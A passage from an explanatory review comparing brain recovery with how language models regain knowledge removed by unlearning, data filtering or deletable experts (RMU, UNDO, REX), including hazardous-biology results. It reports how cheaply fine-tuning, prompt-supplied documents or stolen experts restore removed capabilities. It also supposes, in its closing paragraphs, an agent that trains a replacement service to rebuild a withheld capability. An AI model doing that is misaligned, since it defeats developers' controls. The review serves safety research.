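Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. They trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document had a label, GRAM closely matched filtering and needed one training run instead of five. When half the documents had no label, the average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with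 GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The researchers attribute this difference to absorption too, though they haven't tested that directly.

They also tried to restore the removed topics with a little retraining. In a small model trained on children's stories, this raised the ratio for those topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. The ratios start high because stories on different topics share most of their language. After MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to give every possible word equal probability, retraining raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98, so almost nothing stayed removed.

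With both GRAM and filtering, the gap between what a model knew about general subjects and what it knew about removed ones was wider in larger models, up to 5 billion weights. A small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns details that appear only in texts on the subject. This is encouraging for bigger systems, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they expect that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily.

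### Copying an unlearned model

All of these methods require training a new model from the start. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a way to make ordinary unlearning last in a model that has already been trained. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, its outputs no longer reflect the suppressed knowledge, so most of that knowledge should not pass to the student.

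Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute. The proposed method, UNDO, instead starts with the unlearned model, partly damages all its weights, and trains it to imitate the undamaged version. More damage means longer training. When applied after unlearning by RMU or MaxEnt, UNDO made models more resistant to relearning the WMDP material in every case tested. It takes considerably more compute than unlearning alone, but a developer who already plans to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run could add the unlearning step beforehand with little extra compute. A student that starts from damaged weights may still retain some of the knowledge they held, so greater resistance to relearning doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

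### Moving knowledge into added experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe a method for finished mixture-of-experts models called REX (relocating into removable experts). It accepts that no existing expert holds a whole subject and builds new ones for the purpose:

1. The developer counts how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, the eight experts with the largest difference between the two are copied, and the copies become the removable experts. The originals stay in place at reduced strength.
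2. Further training follows masking rules like Shilov's. Hazardous text can change only the removable experts, and general text can change only the original ones, with the removable experts switched off. Both kinds can change the router.
3. Two additions to the loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the removable experts and keep general text away from them.
4. The developer deletes the removable experts and applies a light round of RMU to what is left.
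5. Before release, the developer puts the removable experts back, fine-tunes the whole model, and deletes them again.

The difference in step 1 is Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general), where f is how often the router chooses expert i. Without the subtraction, the method would mostly copy the experts that are busy on every subject. One of the additions in step 3, with the settings for biology in the model Qwen3.5, is:

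on hazardous text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: 1 × max(0, z − 0.02)

Here z is the share of the routing weight that goes to the removable experts. If that share is 25 per cent on hazardous text, the addition is 6 × 0.5 = 3, and it falls to zero once the share reaches 75 per cent. The other addition penalizes the router when a removable expert comes close to being chosen for general text.

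"Relocating" is slightly misleading for what happened in Qwen3.5. For biology, Jin and colleagues kept the copied experts fixed during step 2, so those experts gained no knowledge beyond what was copied. The router learned to use them for hazardous text, while the weakened originals trained only on general text and lost some of their knowledge.

The researchers ran a control on another model, Intern-S2, before the round of RMU, to show that it mattered which experts they deleted. With no experts deleted, the model scored 79.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. Deleting eight random original experts from every layer left the score at 78.9 per cent on average, while deleting the eight removable experts lowered it to 64.3 per cent. Both deletions had nearly the same effect on general knowledge.

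### What happens when the cut model is fine-tuned

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which they had removed life-science material. The table gives Qwen3.5's percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 83.2, and guessing would give 25. The last column shows how much of the initial drop remained after fine-tuning.

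| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the drop that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 13% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the removable experts in place | 32.4 | 42.8 | 80% |
| REX, fine-tuned without them | 32.4 | 63.0 | 40% |

The main result, 42.8 per cent, comes from a model that was fine-tuned with its removable experts in place and lost them afterwards. The router kept sending anything related to biology to those experts, so most of the changes that would have restored the model's knowledge of biology occurred there and were removed with them. This is useful to a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. But someone who downloads the released model would fine-tune it without those experts, so the changes would occur in the parts that remain.

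To check how the method works, the researchers fine-tuned the cut model alone. Its score, which had fallen from 62.9 to 32.4 per cent after the round of RMU, rose to 63.0. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone the suppression by RMU but not the effect of the deletion. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3 per cent before RMU, 29.6 after it and 64.6 after fine-tuning alone. In the third model, Gemma 4, fine-tuning undid only part of the effect of RMU.

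So the deletion itself lasted, but it accounted for less than half of the original drop in Qwen3.5. REX still did better than RMU in every comparison. For computer security, the cut Qwen3.5 rose only from 28.2 to 35.9 per cent when fine-tuned alone, while the model treated with RMU rose from 27.5 to 40.6. But in the biology test, REX reduced Qwen3.5's general knowledge more than RMU did. Its MMLU score after fine-tuning was 78.7 per cent with REX and 82.0 with RMU. Most of that loss was in subjects close to biology, such as medicine.

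Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final released version a second time, and none of their fine-tuning used hazardous text. Their results show how well the removal survives ordinary use by people who aren't trying to reverse it.

### What a determined retrainer can do

Even complete removal can't stop someone from teaching a model the subject again. In Shilov's Wikipedia test, the original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, 3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion. The masked and strictly filtered models needed 92 million to catch up, about two-thirds as many. They needed fewer, even though their savings were zero, because they already knew English and a good deal of other science. The more capable a model is in general, the less data it may need to learn a missing subject, however well the developer removed it.

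A retrainer needs the right text. Ordinary web pages were enough to restore biology after unlearning in Doshi and Stickland's tests, but they can't supply facts that the model never learned and the pages don't contain. Collecting suitable text on a dangerous subject takes expertise, which is the main obstacle that removal creates. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. O'Brien's largest retraining runs used 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the original training data. Roland's attempts to restore a subject in the larger models used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that training on far more would partly restore it even in a filtered model.

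Someone with the right documents may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering removes the facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activity on harmful text much as RMU does, helped against this. But when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents, every defence they tested failed.

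Methods with removable parts have a weakness that filtering does not. If the developer keeps the deleted part for authorised users, anyone who steals it could restore the capability to the public version. When Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back into the cut and cleaned Qwen3.5, its score on hazardous biology rose from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent with no training.

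## Where the comparison between brains and AI systems holds and where it fails

Brains and language models can both keep working after losing a part, and both often regain an ability that seemed lost. But the causes can differ, and a finding about brains helps predict what a model will do only if the causes are similar. The table pairs each brain case with its nearest counterpart in a model.

| In the brain | In a model | Is the likeness in the cause or only in the outcome? |
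|---|---|---|
| Unmasking | Self-repair | Partly in the cause: a response that already existed counts for more once a stronger one is gone |
| A mirror-image area takes on more work | A similar expert runs in place of a deleted one | Partly in the cause: both need abilities that overlapped before the loss, but the brain area must also learn |
| Spared tissue relearns a skill | Fine-tuning restores a skill | Probably in the cause after partial damage, only in the outcome after unlearning |
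| A function never develops | Developers filter the training data | In the cause, which is missing experience, but the outcomes differ |
| A second lesion | A second ablation | Neither: these are tests, and they share the same logic |

### Compensation without new learning

When a monkey's finger loses its nerve supply or a language model loses an attention head, the immediate compensation involves no new learning. In monkeys, the crude new cortical map then became orderly over weeks and months, but a model with fixed weights will not compensate any better with time.

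After a stroke early in life, the mirror-image area in the other hemisphere needs years of development before it can take over language, even if it already handles some. When an engineer deletes an expert from a mixture-of-experts model, a similar expert runs in its place immediately, but it helps only to the extent that it can already do what the deleted one did.

Engineers can also duplicate part of a model exactly, and no brain contains such a duplicate. When Jin and colleagues made removable experts by copying existing ones, they had to weaken the originals, because an original at full strength competes with its copy for the same tokens and makes the subject much harder to separate. Switching the originals off would have severely damaged the model's general abilities.

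### Relearning, and learning for the first time

Fine-tuning is most like rehabilitation when the damage is partial. In the small networks of the 1980s, what survived the damage made relearning faster. The same is plausible for a stroke patient, though nobody can measure the strengths of a person's neural connections to check. Unlearning destroys nothing, so a model that recovers from it is more like a patient who has stopped using a weak hand but can still move it.

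People adopted from abroad as children give a closer comparison. Korean-born adoptees who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands have no conscious memory of Korean as adults, yet they relearn its speech sounds faster than other people. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this change of language by training speech recognition models of 109 million weights on German, then switching them abruptly to French. Accuracy in German fell to 25.9 per cent, about what the models scored on scrambled audio. Accuracy in French reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for models trained only on French.

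When the researchers went back to training on German, the models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only models, so savings were 0.14. They also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models that had started with English, so most of the benefit came from German in particular. These savings are modest compared with the 0.86 that Shilov and colleagues found after unlearning. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but long training on something else seems to erase more than unlearning does.

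A person born blind and a model trained on filtered data have both lacked some kind of input. How much sight a child gains from cataract surgery depends on how early the cataract formed and how long it lasted, but timing does not seem to limit what a filtered model can learn later in the same way.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights on educational web text, leaving out the most medical fifth of it. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text did. The largest model, originally trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. Part of what it learned may have been the style of research papers, so the figure probably exaggerates how quickly it learned medicine.

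Glarou and Jaggi also tried actively suppressing the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. This reduced the model's general ability only slightly and raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01 per cent of the original training.

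A model can know very little about a subject and still learn it quickly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a ratio of about one-thirtieth. Both ratios measure how much is missing before any retraining, so they don't measure how much work it would take to restore it.

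### Testing what a recovered ability depends on

Plantinga and colleagues tested what remained of a forgotten language, using the same logic as the second-lesion tests on monkeys and the similar test on GPT-2's backup heads. They swapped groups of layers between models that had once been trained on German and models that had not. Layers from different models don't fit together exactly, so the researchers retrained the connecting parts on French before training both sets of models on German. Swapping the earliest layers, which process raw sound, most reduced the advantage from earlier training on German.

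Nobody could exchange auditory cortex between two people, so researchers can test models much more thoroughly in this way.

### Who does the retraining

A stroke patient practises with every attempt to pick up a cup, even without a therapist. But developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*). The model can still use information in its prompt, but doing so doesn't change the weights. As long as the developer keeps control of those weights, a removed capability is therefore more likely to stay removed than the brain cases would suggest.

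Once someone else has the weights, the comparison with brains underestimates how easily a removed capability can be restored. A patient's everyday life involves a mixture of tasks, few of them ideal for recovery, whereas a retrainer can choose text on exactly the missing subject and search for the most effective way to train on it. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to restore the capability under whichever settings worked fastest, which is the right way to judge a defence against a deliberate attack.

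Someone retraining a model can also make copies of it and discard the failed attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of restoring a capability, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. An attack with a 1 per cent success rate would therefore be a serious threat, even though a therapy that helped one patient in a hundred would be close to useless.

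### Build and room

The experts in a layer of a new model usually differ only in their random starting weights, whereas cortical areas differ in structure, as *Against cortical reorganisation* stresses. We therefore can't infer from one expert learning another's function whether touch cortex could learn grammar. But some parts of a model also differ in structure, and an MLP block can't simply replace a lost attention head.

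A child with one hemisphere may also run short of cortex, an idea known as crowding. Large networks can avoid this kind of shortage. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image networks first on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with mostly correct labels. Even after long training, narrow networks trained this way were less accurate than narrow networks that had started with correct labels. The order made almost no difference in wide networks. The narrow networks had reused many of the units most active in the first phase, while the wide ones relied more on other units.

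But a large model doesn't always have room to spare. Harwani and Zheng also trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights, giving the larger ones more text. At every size, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish were worse at English than models that had English throughout. Some of the gap may be due to less training on English, but the result suggests that spare room depends on how much a model has to learn as well as on how many weights it has.

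### Sensitive periods in networks

An artificial network doesn't age biologically, so ageing can't explain a sensitive period in one. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred pictures to imitate a cataract, then gave it 160 full passes through the clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network was permanently less accurate, making up to three times as many errors as a normal one. Forty passes of blur did the most harm when they began around pass 30, and little or none when they began late in training.

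Starting the training with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, since the network could keep its early layers and adjust the later ones. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, because blurred pictures train a network to ignore fine detail, while noise contains no information about real pictures. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. Normally it depended most on the middle layers. After prolonged blur, it depended on the top layers, and continued to do so once the pictures were clear.

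Competition can produce a similar effect. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that kittens raised with one eye closed saw very poorly with that eye after it was opened. Closing both eyes did less harm, which suggests that the open eye had been gaining at the other's expense. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced this with two pathways, A and B, that share one output. For any feature of the input, B's weights change according to:

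change in one of B's weights ∝ (product of B's other weights) × (S − a − b)

Here S is how strongly the feature should affect the output, and a and b are what the two pathways already contribute. Suppose S is 10 and the researchers block B until A has learned the whole feature. Then a is 10 and b is close to 0, so the last bracket is close to 0 and B has almost nothing to learn from. If they permanently disable that feature in A, the bracket stays near 10, and B learns the feature once they unblock B. Rainer Guillery saw something similar in 1972, when damage to part of the open eye's retina let the closed eye keep some use.

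The first factor in the formula explains why a head start matters. A pathway with larger weights learns faster, and its lead grows more in a deeper network because more weights are multiplied together. The head start changes how much each pathway contributes to the output, but not how accurate the output ends up.

Language models, however, can lack the sensitive period that people have for a second language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on German or Finnish and then on English. These models learned English at least as well as models that had alternated between both languages from the start, and they forgot most of their first language. People who start a second language late usually learn it less well but keep their first. The models showed this human pattern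 only when the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first language.

The speech models are consistent with this. They too learned their second language fully and lost the use of their first, and what was left of the first showed only when they were retrained. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their models had enough spare capacity to avoid becoming fixed in what they had learned, which fits Harwani and Zheng's results with wide networks.

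So networks can have sensitive periods, but don't always. Glarou and Jaggi held the number of suppression steps fixed and found that medicine was harder to relearn when suppression started later in training than when it started at the beginning. Their results don't support the hope that blocking a subject early makes it permanently hard to learn, which would be useful for removal. In larger models, however, an early start did less damage to related subjects.

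### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn after very long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. In related experiments, many units had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at each step prevented the decline.

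Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models of 5 million to 314 million weights. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens at a time, and went round the cycle repeatedly. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how fast it learned, then discarded the copy. Every model eventually became slower, the larger ones later. The onset roughly followed this formula:

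T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. T is about 360 (1.8 trillion tokens) for a model with 1 billion weights, and the equivalent for 7 billion weights is about 9 trillion tokens. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the sizes tested.

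This slowdown in learning is unlikely to protect a model from retraining. The formula predicts when learning starts to slow down, not when it stops. For a model with 8 billion weights, it puts that point at around 10 trillion training tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. Yet after a Llama 3 model had unlearned biology, Doshi and Stickland restored the knowledge by training the model on ordinary web text.

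Long training may instead make fine-tuning more damaging. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1-billion-weight model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the longer-trained version did 2 to 3 per cent worse on some tests. The study found that the same change to the weights disrupts more existing knowledge in models trained for longer. It found no such loss in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Retraining might therefore recover a missing subject but damage others, which would matter little to someone who wanted only that subject.

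AI systems may also find it harder to learn new material late in their original training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that specialised data was less effective when added late, and that using a higher proportion of it did not make up for the delay.

### Removable parts or separate services

A developer who wants to be able to withdraw a capability can build one general model with removable parts, or keep the capability in a separate system. Eric Drexler described a version of the second approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each built for a bounded task, rather than a single general agent. Some of these services could develop new ones.

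The reasons for building a model with removable parts are mainly practical. A single model has to learn what related subjects such as medicine and biology share only once, and one training run can supply both the full and the reduced version. But some knowledge of the subject usually remains outside the part that the developer removes. Jin's method leaves some of it in the original experts and some in parts of the model that the relocation never changes.

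If a developer runs separate AI systems and only one has ever learned a subject, switching that one off leaves no trace of the subject in the others. The developer can also publish the others and keep that one private.

This works only if the services differ in what they have learned, not just in what people use them for. Ten services fine-tuned from the same general model may all retain what it learned about a subject that only one of them is supposed to handle. Training each service from scratch on filtered text would avoid this, but it costs more, and filters miss some of the relevant text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

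Neither design is secure if a capable general model keeps running without the missing part and can still learn. Use alone won't bring the capability back if the model's weights are fixed, but a model that keeps training on what users write might relearn the subject without anyone intending it, as a patient recovers through daily life. Relearning seems likely after unlearning, but a model that never learned the facts could gain only what the new text contains or implies.

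A general model might also rebuild the service instead of relearning the subject. An agent that can find documents, write training code and pay for computing power could train a replacement, and in Drexler's scheme some services exist to do this kind of work. The brain cases offer no parallel, since a patient's remaining hemisphere can't grow a new one. Keeping capabilities in separate services therefore makes them easier to remove cleanly only if the developer also controls which of the remaining systems can train others, and on what data.
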